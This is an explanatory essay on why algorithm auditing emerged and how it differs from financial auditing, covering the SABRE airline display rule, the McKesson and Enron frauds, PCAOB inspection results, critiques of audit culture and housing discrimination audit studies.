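# Algorithm auditing: why it emerged and how it differs from financial auditing

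## Why automated decisions came to need outside checks

An algorithm audit is a systematic check of software that makes decisions about people or produces scores and rankings that other people use to make decisions. The auditor looks for bias, error or a breach of rules. Audits take different forms, such as a researcher sending a search engine thousands of test queries or a state audit office examining a ministry's files on its fraud-detection model. Most of this work dates from the past ten years, but the problem behind it is much older. A well-documented early case comes from the sale of airline tickets.

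### SABRE and the 1984 display rule

American Airlines and IBM built SABRE, a computer system for booking flights, around 1960. From 1976, travel agents could use it from terminals in their own offices. It also listed other airlines' flights, because a system that covered only one carrier was of little use to agents.

American's staff noticed that agents tended to book the first flight listed, even when a later entry suited the traveller better. The airline's own 1982 study found that agents chose the top line more than half the time. A group inside the airline worked on what it called "screen science". *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) describes how the group chose ranking criteria that American's flights met, such as particular connecting points.

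The Seventh Circuit's ruling in *United Air Lines, Inc. v. C.A.B.* (1985) uses a made-up case to show how such a bias could work. Suppose United, which ran the second-largest booking system, adds a "penalty" of 30 minutes to every rival's departure time. Frontier has a nonstop flight from Denver to New York at noon, and United has one at 12:25. When a customer asks for a flight at about noon, the computer ranks Frontier's flight as if it left at 12:30, so United's comes first. The screen still shows the true times, so an alert agent is not fooled, but it has room for only eight flights, and a few such devices can push a better flight on to the next screen. The judges thought the advantage looked small but was apparently worth millions of dollars. American had more to gain than United, since agencies with 43 per cent of the trade used its system.

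American's president, Robert Crandall, did not deny any of this before Congress in 1983. He said the preferential display of American's flights, and the resulting market share, were "the competitive raison d'etre" for building SABRE. (Sandvig and colleagues take the quotation from Thomas Petzinger's 1996 history of the airline industry.) Congress had already asked the Civil Aeronautics Board, then the industry's economic regulator, to investigate, and the Board issued a rule against biased displays in July 1984.

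The rule also gave outsiders a right to information. Under the Department of Transportation's *Display of information* (2012), each system must give "any person upon request" the criteria it uses to order flights, the weight of each criterion and the specifications the programmers used to build the algorithm. The same section bans any ranking factor that relates, directly or indirectly, to the airline's identity. The rule is in Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, section 255.4(b)(3); Sandvig and colleagues cite Title 15, apparently a misprint.

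Disclosure did not end the dispute. *Airline Competition* (1986), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, found that rival airlines still alleged screen bias 18 months after the rules took effect. GAO did not examine how well the government was enforcing the rules. A list of criteria and weights could not have settled the dispute, because someone would still have had to run searches and check whether the results appeared in the order the criteria should produce.

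The display rule lapsed on 31 July 2004. By then the US airlines had sold their stakes in the booking systems, which, according to the Department of Transportation's *Computer Reservations System (CRS) Regulations* (2004), removed the main reason for regulation. The current rule, in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal code, is milder. It requires an operator whose display favours particular airlines to say so at the top of each set of results.

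### The parties to an audit

SABRE was an automated decision system in the broad sense: software that makes decisions about people, or produces a score, ranking or recommendation that people use to decide. If someone had audited it, American would have been the auditee, the organisation whose system or accounts the auditor examines. Travel agents and their customers would have been relying parties, who use an audit's result because they cannot check for themselves. Investors, regulators and job applicants can also be relying parties. The audit criterion, the rule or standard the auditor judges the findings against, would have been the ban on ranking by airline identity.

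In a first-party audit, American Airlines would have used its own staff to examine its SABRE reservation system. In a second-party audit, it would have hired a contractor, and in a third-party audit, an outsider with no contract with American would have done the work. Some laws use "third-party" for a firm hired by the organization being audited, which is a second party by these definitions.

*Auditing AI*, an open-access book that MIT Press published in 2026, is the fullest recent treatment for general readers. The Marquand House Collective, which wrote the book, includes Karrie Karahalios, who also co-wrote the 2014 paper with Sandvig (Berkman Klein Center, 2026, *Auditing AI*). The collective defines an audit as a "rigorous and systematic evaluation of the core claims, expectations, or standards" that apply to an AI system (quoted in Diakopoulos, 2026, *Auditing AI Behavior*). That definition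 would cover an inspection of source code or office procedures. Danaé Metaxa, who co-wrote the book, defines an audit more narrowly, as finding out how a system works "without direct access to the internals of that system" (interviewed in Scheffler, 2026, *Opening AI's black box*). Diakopoulos distinguishes audits by their independence, and would rather call a product team's check of its own product an "evaluation" or "assurance" exercise.

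### The argument for outside audits

The argument for outside checks has four premises. Automated decisions matter to the people they affect. Those people cannot follow the logic, because it is secret or too complex. Bias shows only as a pattern across many cases, so no affected person can see it from their own case. The operator could see the pattern but has little reason to look. If all this is true, somebody other than the operator has to gather many cases and examine them.

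Few people would dispute that a risk score matters to a defendant. Sandvig and colleagues go much further, arguing that virtually any algorithm may deserve scrutiny, whether or not anyone has broken a law. They cite the "reply girls" of 2012, women who posted videos with suggestive thumbnails on YouTube and marked them as responses to popular topical clips so that the site's software would recommend them next. Viewers who clicked presumably got what they wanted. The worry was that YouTube might come to link politics with breasts on a large scale, though the paper concedes that nobody had studied the effect. Cases like this are a rather weak argument for outside checks, and much of the later research is closer to them than to criminal justice. Of the 62 audits reviewed in Bandy's *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), 25 concerned search and four concerned criminal justice.

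Platforms guard their ranking code as a trade secret. The 1984 rule came close to requiring publication, but Sandvig and colleagues doubt that this would be enough. Publication also helps spammers, so when Reddit published its code it withheld a portion known as "vote fuzzing", without which spam programs could have wrecked its voting system. To avoid this problem, the legal scholar Frank Pasquale had proposed that trusted experts hold the code in escrow, but they would still have to understand it. A large ranking program is written by many engineers and contains no line telling it to discriminate by race. The same code may treat people fairly with one dataset and unfairly with another. Expert programmers who read Reddit's published ranking code disagreed in public about what it did, and some ended up feeding data into it and watching what came out.

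This argument seems right for large systems but is weaker for small ones. A half-hour penalty on rival airlines would have stood out in an honest list of criteria and weights, and so would an odd weight in a scoring formula with a dozen inputs. Publishing the rules of such systems would reveal much of what an auditor looks for, although it still takes a test to show that the software in use matches the published document. Code can also be useful to an auditor even when it is hard to read. Diakopoulos treats the power to choose inputs and observe outputs as a bare minimum, and points out that source code, model parameters and training data can widen what an audit covers, but outsiders seldom get access to these. Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak (2024), in *WEIRD Audits?*, found only one code audit among 176 studies of online platforms, and it dealt with open-source news apps.

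An invented example shows why people can miss a pattern that affects them. A welfare office uses software to flag claims for fraud investigation. Groups A and B each have 100 claimants, 10 of whom have cheated. In group A, the software flags 17 people, of whom 8 cheated and 9 are honest. In group B, it flags 26 people, of whom 8 cheated and 18 are honest.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate: share of the group that receives the favourable outcome (here, no investigation) | 83 of 100 = 83% | 74 of 100 = 74% |
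| False positive rate: among people for whom the predicted event does not happen (here, the honest), the share wrongly flagged | 9 of 90 = 10% | 18 of 90 = 20% |

An honest claimant in group B is twice as likely to be investigated as one in group A, and neither can tell this from the letter that opens the investigation. An auditor can calculate selection rates from the decisions and each person's group, but to calculate false positive rates, the auditor must also know who cheated, including among the people nobody investigated.

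The airline case mostly supports this. A 1983 analysis for United, which GAO describes, concluded that equipping a travel agent with United's system instead of another airline's would raise United's revenues by 13 per cent. United later argued that only part of that gain should count. No single booking would have revealed the gain, whatever its size, and economists working on Continental Airlines' suit against American and United had to estimate the bias's effects. *Estimating the Effects of Display Bias in Computer Reservation Systems* (1990) draws on that work.

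People noticed SABRE's bias without statistics. Travel agents saw its displays repeatedly. New York Air announced new flights from La Guardia to Detroit in 1981, and when they soon sank to the bottom of the display, the airline could see the effect in its bookings. Sometimes a handful of queries is enough. In 2010 the economist Benjamin Edelman found that Google returned its own health service first for health-related keywords. Statistics are most necessary when people encounter a system only once, as defendants and job applicants usually do.

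Sandvig and colleagues use the term "Crandall's complaint" for the idea that nobody would pay for an expensive algorithm without being free to bias it in their own favour. Where that bias is the source of profit, as it was at American Airlines, the operator clearly will not seek an audit. Where bias is accidental, the operator's motives are less clear, and some companies have tested for it. Bandy describes a test at LinkedIn in which a redesigned search for job candidates gave results representative by gender for 95 per cent of queries, compared with 50 per cent under the old version. LinkedIn then adopted the new version worldwide. Urman and colleagues found only three studies by platforms themselves, from Alibaba, Twitter and LinkedIn. Because companies may well run tests that they never publish, this small number is better evidence that outsiders rarely see the results than that companies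 do not test. The case for outside checks is therefore safer if it rests on outsiders' lack of access than on companies' unwillingness to test.

Even with that correction, the argument does not settle who the outsider should be. A hired contractor can examine the system's internals but depends on the operator for payment, while a researcher with no contract is independent but sees mostly outputs. SABRE was challenged largely by competitors, who had lawyers and a commercial grievance, but a rejected job applicant has no comparable company to take up the case.

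### How the practice grew, and how the word stretched

University researchers took up much of that work, and two literature reviews show when it grew. Bandy screened just over 500 papers and identified 62 audits, including one from 2012, two from 2016, 8 from 2017, 14 from 2018 and 22 from 2019. Urman and colleagues covered studies through the end of 2024 but counted only audits of systems that the public can use directly. They found fewer than five studies a year before 2017, more than 20 a year from 2021, and more than 30 in both 2023 and 2024. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of AI audits, retrieved 1,086 records from one database alone, although a query that broad also catches articles about accountants who use AI.

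Part of the apparent growth reflects wider use of the term "algorithm audit". Both earlier reviews searched for that phrase and for papers that cite Sandvig and colleagues, which makes work from before 2014 harder to find. Bandy had to add many early studies from other sources. For the latest years, the counts probably understate the growth. Urman and colleagues found 13 audits of generative AI and suspect that many more exist under other names.

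The term "audit" has been used loosely for algorithms from the start. Sandvig and colleagues took it from the audit study, a field experiment that US government economists developed in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing, and they acknowledged that they were stretching the word. One of their five designs consists of reading code and another of asking users what they saw, and neither has the random assignment that makes an audit study an experiment. Bandy, who needed a definition that could sort hundreds of papers, chose "an empirical study investigating a public algorithmic system for potential problematic behavior", and Urman and colleagues kept most of it. The definition doesn't require an independent auditor, a relying party or a criterion that the auditor fixes beforehand, so almost any empirical study that looks for problems in a public algorithm qualifies. Audits have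 also come to cover more subjects. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) includes ethics, fairness, security and performance among the qualities that an audit may assess.

The missing criterion matters most for what Bandy calls distortion, meaning media that misrepresent an underlying reality. Of the 62 studies, 29 examined distortion and 21 examined discrimination, for which the law often provides a criterion. Several of the 29 found that Google's results leaned slightly to the left, while others did not. Even if the lean is real, it is a fault only if the results should look different, and there is no agreed rule on whether they should mirror the press, the electorate or neither. Sandvig and colleagues recognized this difficulty in 2014, when they wrote that algorithms had no "accounting standard".

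Algorithm auditing emerged because software began to make or influence important decisions whose biases are visible only across many cases, and the operators who held the data on those cases had little reason to publish it. It differs from financial auditing mainly in the standards available. Financial auditors judge accounts against established accounting standards, while algorithm auditors often have to justify the standard they apply as well as their findings.

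## How a financial audit works, and how auditing spread beyond accounts

Accountants audited companies for most of a century before their profession agreed on the kind of standards that algorithm auditors now lack. The word "audit" comes from the Latin for a hearing, because Roman officials examined accounts that people gave aloud. *Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023), a review of what AI audits could borrow from other fields, traces modern auditing to the large industrial companies of the nineteenth century. Shareholders left professional managers to run these companies and had no practical way to check what the managers told them. From 1844, Britain's Joint Stock Companies Act required directors to give investors audited statements.

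Parliament dropped that duty for most companies in 1856 and restored it in 1900. In between, judges set the minimum an auditor had to do. In the Kingston Cotton Mill case of 1896, a manager had exaggerated the mill's stock for years, and the auditors had accepted his signed certificates. The Court of Appeal found no fault with them. Lord Justice Lopes held that an auditor was a watchdog, not a bloodhound, and could trust a company's officers unless something looked suspicious.

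### The McKesson & Robbins fraud

Auditors in the United States worked in much the same way until the end of the 1930s. They rarely watched a client count its stock, and many argued that they lacked the expertise to identify the goods. McKesson & Robbins, a large drug wholesaler, listed $44.3 million of stock and $25.8 million of customers' debts on its balance sheet for the end of 1937. A committee of the American Institute of Accountants (1939) told members in a confidential letter that about $10 million of the stock and $9 million of the debts did not exist. A later case study, *McKesson & Robbins (1938)*, puts the invented items at more than a fifth of the company's stated assets.

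The president, F. Donald Coster, was Philip Musica, a convicted swindler. Three of his brothers helped him under false names, two inside the company as assistant treasurer and head of the stock department, and one from outside. Their scheme ran through the Connecticut division's trade in crude drugs, the raw materials of medicines. On paper, five Canadian suppliers sold drugs to McKesson and stored them until an agency called W. W. Smith & Co. found buyers abroad. The buyers supposedly paid Manning & Company, a Canadian finance house, which then paid the suppliers, so the money seemed to circulate without having to reach McKesson. The suppliers, the agency and the finance house were all fronts, and forged invoices, shipping notices and monthly statements backed up every step.

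Price Waterhouse, the auditor, spent 21,000 hours on the 1937 audit. Its staff checked stock sheets against the company's own stock records and compared prices with those in trade journals. They also received letters, posted directly to their offices, in which the five suppliers appeared to confirm how much stock they were holding, but these were forged too. The auditors never inspected the drugs, and they wrote to none of the customers behind more than 700 unpaid balances. *McKesson & Robbins* (Baxter, 1999) traces both gaps to 1924, when the firm accepted the audit and agreed to leave these steps out. Coster asked the auditors not to contact the debtors, and they saw no need to because the books showed customers paying soon after the year end and W. W. Smith had guaranteed losses of up to $900,000.

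The crude drugs department kept its invented paperwork in excellent order. When the fraud came to light, a Price Waterhouse man protested that the department was "the best-run department in the business", according to Time's *Price, Water-house Pays*. The company's treasurer, Julian Thompson, made more progress by asking where the department's profits went. Time's *Drug Mystery* explains that each year they went back on the books as more stock and more debts owed by customers. The New York Stock Exchange suspended trading in the company's shares in December 1938.

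In 1939 the accountants' institute added two duties, which appear in its *Statements on Auditing Procedure*. Wherever practicable and reasonable, auditors had to attend the client's stocktaking and test the count, and write to customers directly to confirm what they owed. The committee behind the change had first called for "physical tests" of stock, but some accountants feared this would make them responsible for the quantities, and in September the committee had to explain what it meant.

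Of the two duties, attending the stocktaking would probably have done more to expose the Musicas' fraud, since a visitor to the Canadian warehouses would have found no drugs. Letters to customers are weaker evidence. The Musicas had forged replies from five suppliers and could have forged customers' replies too, though forging 700 would have taken a lot of work.

After holding hearings, the securities regulator, the SEC (1940), concluded that Price Waterhouse had largely followed the customary procedures of the time. It blamed the failure on the staff's lack of vigilance and curiosity in carrying them out, a problem that more procedures would not have fixed.

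### Enron and the end of self-regulation

American accountants went on writing their own auditing standards, and from the 1970s their firms reviewed one another's work. The business of auditing changed more than this oversight. From the 1980s, as Mökander describes, auditors moved from checking past transactions towards assessing business risks and advising managers on how to handle them. The advice could earn a firm more than the audit. In 2000 Arthur Andersen charged Enron, a Texas energy trader, $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work.

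Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, weeks after admitting that partnerships run by its finance chief had helped it hide debts and inflate profits. Staff at Andersen, its auditor, had shredded Enron papers as investigators closed in, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. In 2002 WorldCom, a telecoms company that Andersen also audited, disclosed that it had recorded $3.8 billion of running costs as investments. WorldCom's internal auditors had uncovered this, which is a point in favour of first-party audits, at least when the staff are persistent.

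The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in July 2002, moved oversight of listed companies' auditors from the profession to a new non-profit body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The PCAOB writes auditing standards and inspects audits under the SEC's supervision. Chief executives and chief financial officers must now personally certify the accounts, and an auditor may no longer keep an audit client's books or design its accounting systems.

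### Planning an audit

Suppose a listed manufacturer's balance sheet includes $150 million owed by customers. By reporting that figure, management claims that the debts exist, that the list of them is complete, that the company has the right to collect them, that customers can be expected to pay about that much, and that the notes to the accounts describe all this properly. Auditors call such claims assertions, and each needs its own evidence. Writing to a customer can confirm that a debt exists, but gives little evidence of whether the customer can pay. To find sales missing from the ledger, an auditor has to start from another source, such as the shipping records.

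The audit criterion is a published set of accounting rules, usually US generally accepted accounting principles or the international standards used in most other countries. The rules cover, for instance, when a company may count a delivery as a sale and how it must allow for customers who won't pay. They leave room for judgement, especially in estimates, but an auditor does not have to decide whether the company is a good business or treats people well.

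Next the auditor decides how large an error must be to matter. An error is material if it would change the decision of someone relying on the accounts. A common rule of thumb is 5 per cent of pre-tax profit, which here is $5 million on a profit of $100 million. Because smaller errors can add up to a material one, the auditor plans the detailed tests around a lower figure, say three-quarters of that, or $3.75 million.

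In Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99, issued in 1999, SEC staff warned companies and auditors against relying on such a percentage alone. Suppose the manufacturer's true profit is $96 million and analysts had forecast $98 million. The $4 million overstatement is below the threshold, but it makes the company appear to have beaten a forecast it missed, which could move the share price. A small error can also keep a company within the terms of a loan, trigger a manager's bonus or conceal an illegal payment. Managers who know the threshold can exploit it, and some had deliberately kept their misstatements just below it. The legal test, from a 1976 Supreme Court case, is whether a reasonable investor would probably consider the matter important.

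Even so, the percentage is a useful starting point, because every error in a set of accounts can be measured in dollars. Errors about people have no common unit, as in the invented welfare office described earlier, where the software flagged 27 honest claimants and missed four who had cheated. There is no accepted way to decide how many needless investigations are as bad as one missed fraud, or whether an error in group B should count for more because that group already suffers more errors.

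The auditor then works out where a material error is most likely. The textbook formula multiplies three probabilities:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that a material error arises. Control risk is the chance that the company's own checks miss it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor misses it too. If inherent risk is 80 per cent, control risk is 50 per cent and the auditor will accept an overall risk of 5 per cent, detection risk can be no higher than 0.05 ÷ (0.8 × 0.5) = 12.5 per cent. If the company's checks are worthless, control risk rises to 100 per cent and the limit falls to 6.25 per cent, so the auditor must test more. In practice, auditors mostly grade these risks as high or low rather than multiplying them, but the reasoning is the same.

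### Gathering evidence and giving an opinion

A company's own checks are called internal controls. One employee might approve new customers, another record the sales and a third bank the payments, so that a thief would need accomplices. This division of work offers little protection when the people who are supposed to check one another are brothers, as at McKesson. The auditor follows some transactions through the system to see whether staff follow the controls. At larger listed companies in the United States, the auditor also gives a separate opinion on the controls over financial reporting.

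Since nobody can check every debt, the auditor takes a sample. One common method gives every dollar in the ledger the same chance of selection, so large balances are picked more often. Suppose $3.75 million of the manufacturer's $150 million, or 2.5 per cent, is fictitious. A dollar picked at random then has a 97.5 per cent chance of being genuine. The chance that 120 dollars picked this way are all genuine is 0.975 to the power of 120, or just under 5 per cent. An auditor who checks 120 and finds nothing wrong can therefore be fairly confident that the fictitious part is smaller than $3.75 million.

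That figure reflects only the chance involved in choosing which debts to check. The auditor must also recognise a false debt, and Price Waterhouse's staff examined many without doing so. Auditors therefore prefer evidence from outside the company. They write to the client's customers and banks themselves and receive the replies directly. This doesn't always work. When the Italian dairy group Parmalat collapsed in 2003, a letter in which Bank of America appeared to confirm a deposit of nearly €4 billion turned out to be a forgery.

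At the end the auditor adds up the errors, asks management to correct them and gives an opinion. An unqualified or "clean" opinion means that the accounts are fairly presented in all material respects. Otherwise the type of opinion depends on what went wrong and how far it spreads:

| | The accounts contain a material error | The auditor could not get enough evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The problem is confined to part of the accounts | Qualified opinion ("except for...") | Qualified opinion |
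| The problem affects the accounts as a whole | Adverse opinion: the accounts are not fairly presented | Disclaimer: the auditor gives no opinion |

Listed American companies almost always get a clean opinion, because the SEC generally won't accept accounts with any other kind. The threat of a bad opinion therefore has most of its effect before the accounts are published, when managers can still change the figures.

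A clean opinion gives reasonable assurance, a high but not absolute level of confidence that auditors do not quantify. A cheaper service, called a review, gives limited assurance. The accountant mostly asks questions and compares figures, then reports that nothing suggested a material error. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar scale, with four levels, for audits of the companies that build the most advanced AI. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out material deception by the company, a standard that the McKesson audit did not meet. Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels impossible with present techniques.

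### Who appoints the auditor, and who can sue

The company pays its auditor, so a financial audit is a second-party audit, meaning one done by a contractor. Accountants nevertheless usually describe the auditor as independent, and Brundage and colleagues call such work "third-party". Legal rules are meant to keep the auditor independent of the managers. At a listed American company, a committee of directors who are not executives must hire the auditor and set the fee, and shareholders usually vote on the choice. Auditors may not own shares in a client. The lead partner must hand over to a colleague after five years, and a member of the audit team must wait a year before becoming the client's finance chief.

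Under these rules, the client still pays the auditor. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, tested how much that matters, using pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally each factory chose and paid its own auditor. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported far fewer polluting factories as compliant, and the factories then cut their emissions. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it can't show how much of the effect came from the fee. But Gujarat's auditors had been reporting suspiciously many readings just under the legal limit, and payment probably had something to do with it.

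Legal liability gives auditors another reason to be careful, though less than one might expect. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused to let a lender recover losses from an auditor who had only been negligent, because auditors might then owe unlimited sums to unlimited numbers of strangers. Congress set a stricter rule for new share issues. Buyers can sue the auditor if the audited accounts in the offer documents are materially false, and the auditor must then prove that the work was reasonably careful. Investors who trade existing shares generally have to show that the auditor knew of the falsehood or was reckless. Price Waterhouse returned more than $500,000 of its fees to settle with McKesson.

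### How often audits fall short

PCAOB inspectors examined parts of 780 audits by 143 firms in 2025. In 23 per cent, they found what the board calls a Part I.A deficiency, meaning the auditor had too little evidence for its opinion when it signed. *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026) gives the 2024 rate as 38 per cent. The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) gave 39 per cent for that year and 46 per cent for 2023. Small firms did worse than large ones. The rate was 32 per cent at American firms with 100 or fewer listed clients and no global network, and 58 per cent at similar foreign firms.

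The six largest firms all improved. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give these deficiency rates:

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

These figures probably overstate how often audits fail in general, because inspectors choose most audits for review because they look risky. An audit can also be deficient when the accounts are right, since an auditor can reach the correct opinion with too little evidence. The Center for Audit Quality, the firms' industry body, also warns in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) against reading the findings as a full assessment of a firm.

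The Big Four's fall from 20 per cent to 8 per cent in a year has attracted suspicion. *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, puts the odds of such a drop happening by chance at 1 in 14,000 and asks whether the regulator has become more lenient. The PCAOB dated all four reports the same day in 2025, but in 2026 the dates ran from 21 May to 22 July. This could mean that some firms got findings removed, though the post acknowledges that this is speculation. EY attributes its own improvement to spending $1 billion on technology and staff.

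The calculation rules out luck, but not a change in which audits the inspectors picked. The new rate is also less unusual when compared with earlier years. The Big Four's combined rate was 12 per cent in 2020 and 16 per cent in 2021, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025), before it jumped to 26 per cent. Regulators elsewhere have seen no such improvement. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* (2026) reports that, in a worldwide survey of inspections at the big international networks, 35 per cent of audits had at least one finding in 2025, up from 26 per cent in 2022. The American figures may be right, but it would be unwise to rely on them before another year or two of inspections.

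The PCAOB still exists in 2026, but it is weaker. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC has since replaced all but one of the board's members. Canadian Accountant reports cuts of 9 per cent to its budget and about 5 per cent to its staff. The board completed 28 enforcement cases over audits in 2025 before its chair left in July, and five in the rest of the year, according to Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026). Demetrios Logothetis, who became chair in February 2026, wants inspectors to draw on the firms' own assessments of which clients are risky, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). Inspectors might then review more audits, but the firms would have some influence over what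 gets inspected. Brundage and colleagues use the PCAOB as a model for their proposed "auditor of auditors" for AI, which is awkward now that the board is weaker.

### Auditing in British hospitals and universities

Mökander points out that workplace safety audits go back to the Industrial Revolution. But in Britain in the 1980s, auditing spread quickly through public services as Margaret Thatcher's government tried to control spending by bodies it did not run directly. An Audit Commission began work in 1983, checking local councils' value for money as well as their accounts, and in 1990 it took on the National Health Service. A 1989 government paper told hospital doctors to take part in "medical audit", a regular review of the care they gave. Universities had their research graded from 1986, with funding tied to the grades, and teaching assessments followed in the 1990s.

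The best-known criticism of the spread of auditing is *The Audit Society* (1997) by Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics. Power called audits "rituals of verification". They reassure people, but nobody can easily tell whether the reassurance is justified, because there is no independent measure of what a good audit achieves. When a scandal shows that an audit has failed, people usually respond by demanding more auditing.

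Power also argued that organisations have to make themselves auditable, by writing down aims, setting up indicators and keeping records of what staff did. An auditor who can't judge a surgeon's skill or a lecturer's ideas can still check that the hospital or university has a system for monitoring them. The audit then covers the system and may reveal little about the work itself. Power warned that staff may produce the paperwork for the auditors and carry on as before, or that the demands of the paperwork may change how they work. McKesson's crude drug department, which kept perfect records of drugs that did not exist, is an extreme case of the first problem.

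Anthropologists were more interested in the latter, since they were living through university audits. In the 1997 essay *Improving Ratings*, Marilyn Strathern reworked a rule from the economist Charles Goodhart into a much-quoted sentence: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Once everybody expects students to get a certain grade, for example, an employer learns less from the grade about any one of them. Strathern later edited *Audit Cultures* (2000), a collection on how such checks affect professional life. *Audit Culture and Anthropology* (1999), by Cris Shore and Susan Wright, treats audit as a technique of government. In their account, lecturers learned to see themselves as units with a measurable output and began to police their own performance, so managers seldom had to give an order.

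Several writers on algorithms have used these ideas, though not always with the same meaning. Mökander repeats Power's phrase about ritual but treats comfort partly as a benefit, because a regular and open procedure can build trust between parties with competing interests. Power worried that people might trust the procedure without good reason. In *Reliance on Metrics Is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (2022), Rachel Thomas and David Uminsky use Strathern's wording to warn about systems that optimise a single number. Brundage and colleagues fear that AI audits could become a "checkbox exercise", so they want auditors to choose their own measures rather than only confirm the ones a company has selected.

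The critics described how audits affected professionals but offered little evidence on whether patients or students fared worse. There is good evidence that a credible audit can improve conduct. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Benjamin Olken (2007) studied more than 600 Indonesian villages building roads with public money. Some villages knew that government auditors would certainly come, while the others faced about a 4 per cent chance of an audit. Engineers dug samples from the finished roads to estimate what the roads had really cost. The certainty of an audit reduced missing spending by eight percentage points.

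England's health service provides evidence for both sides. In the early 2000s the government set targets for waiting times, published the results and threatened to dismiss managers who missed them. Carol Propper and colleagues (2008) compared England with Scotland, which had no such regime, and found that the targets reduced long waits. But Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood showed in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006) that some ambulance services had recorded an implausible number of arrivals just inside the eight-minute limit. Strathern's sentence describes the ambulance records well, but patients would not necessarily have been better off without the targets.

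Indonesian villagers and English hospital managers both had reason to fear what would happen after a bad result. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, included this possibility in his 2007 definition of accountability. An actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In company law the directors are the actor and the shareholders are the forum. The auditor only helps the shareholders judge whether the directors' explanation is true. In *What to Account for when Accounting for Algorithms*, Maranke Wieringa (2020) used Bovens's definition to organise a review of research on algorithmic accountability. Judged by this definition, many algorithm audits have a weakness even when their methods are sound. Researchers who test a company's software from outside can publish their findings,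 but the company need not answer them and can carry on as before unless a regulator, a court or the press takes up the result.

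## Housing and hiring experiments that gave algorithm audits their method

Outsiders tested businesses without their cooperation long before there was software to test. In the 1940s and 1950s, American civic groups worked with social scientists on "community self-surveys" of race relations, in which local people did the interviewing. Few laws protected civil rights, so the groups had to rely on persuading people with evidence of discrimination. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) quotes a 1951 manual's argument that people find knowledge more authentic when they gather it themselves.

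Interviews are a poor way to catch discrimination because people tend to give answers that make them look good. Gaddis (2017), in *An Introduction to Audit Studies in the Social Sciences*, gives this as the main reason for using audit studies. In these studies, researchers send out matched testers or applications that differ in one trait, such as race, and compare the responses. In an early version in New York in 1950, the Committee on Civil Rights in East Manhattan sent 153 volunteers to 62 restaurants, some in teams of Black diners and others in white control teams, to see whether staff treated them differently, according to HuffPost's *The Jim Crow North?*. Schuman, Singer and Donovan, in *Discriminatory behavior in New York restaurants*, describe a 1981 repeat with 49 volunteers.

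Scholars and community groups began sending pairs of testers to landlords in the 1950s, as Oh and Yinger recount, and the practice spread as fair housing laws passed. *The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing* (Urman, Smirnov and Lasser, 2023) describes a test from the early 1970s at 25 apartment buildings. Landlords told 80 per cent of the white couples but fewer than half of the minority couples that flats were available.

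### The 1977 housing study

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) took the method nationwide in 1977 and gave it a standard procedure. HUD's report, *Measuring Racial Discrimination in American Housing Markets* (Wienk, Reid and colleagues, 1979), took its definition of an audit from a 1973 publication by National Neighbors, a fair housing group. This suggests that the method did not originate with HUD's economists, whom Sandvig and colleagues credit with developing it.

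About 300 Black and 300 white testers carried out 3,264 audits in 40 metropolitan areas. Each audit paired a Black tester with a white tester of the same sex and similar age and appearance, and the two reported similar incomes and family sizes. HUD's contractor chose estate agents and rental complexes at random from newspaper advertisements. The testers visited one after the other and asked for the same kind of home. Each then filled in a long form out of the agent's sight, and the pair could not compare notes until all the audits in their area were finished.

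The main measure combined several items, such as whether the agent had a suitable flat and how many other flats the agent mentioned. A tester counted as favoured if the agent treated them better on at least one item and worse on none.

| | No difference | White tester favoured | Black tester favoured | Net difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rentals | 31% | 48% | 21% | 27 points |
| Sales | 37% | 39% | 24% | 15 points |

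HUD reported the net difference as the level of discrimination. Two testers can get different answers by accident, for instance if somebody rents the last flat between their visits. Accidents should favour each tester equally often, so subtracting the cases that favoured one tester from those that favoured the other removes them. But any agents who deliberately favoured Black customers would also cancel out some of those who discriminated against them.

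Even the lower figures add up over a search. If 27 per cent of rental agents discriminate, a Black person who visits four of them has a 1 − 0.73⁴ = 72 per cent chance of meeting at least one who does.

The study's estimates for individual cities were much less precise. In Akron, Ohio, the net difference for sales was 32 points, but the true figure could have been from 9 to 55. In the Albany area, the net difference was 7 points, with a range from −19 to 33. The department published these numbers with a warning not to use them to rank cities.

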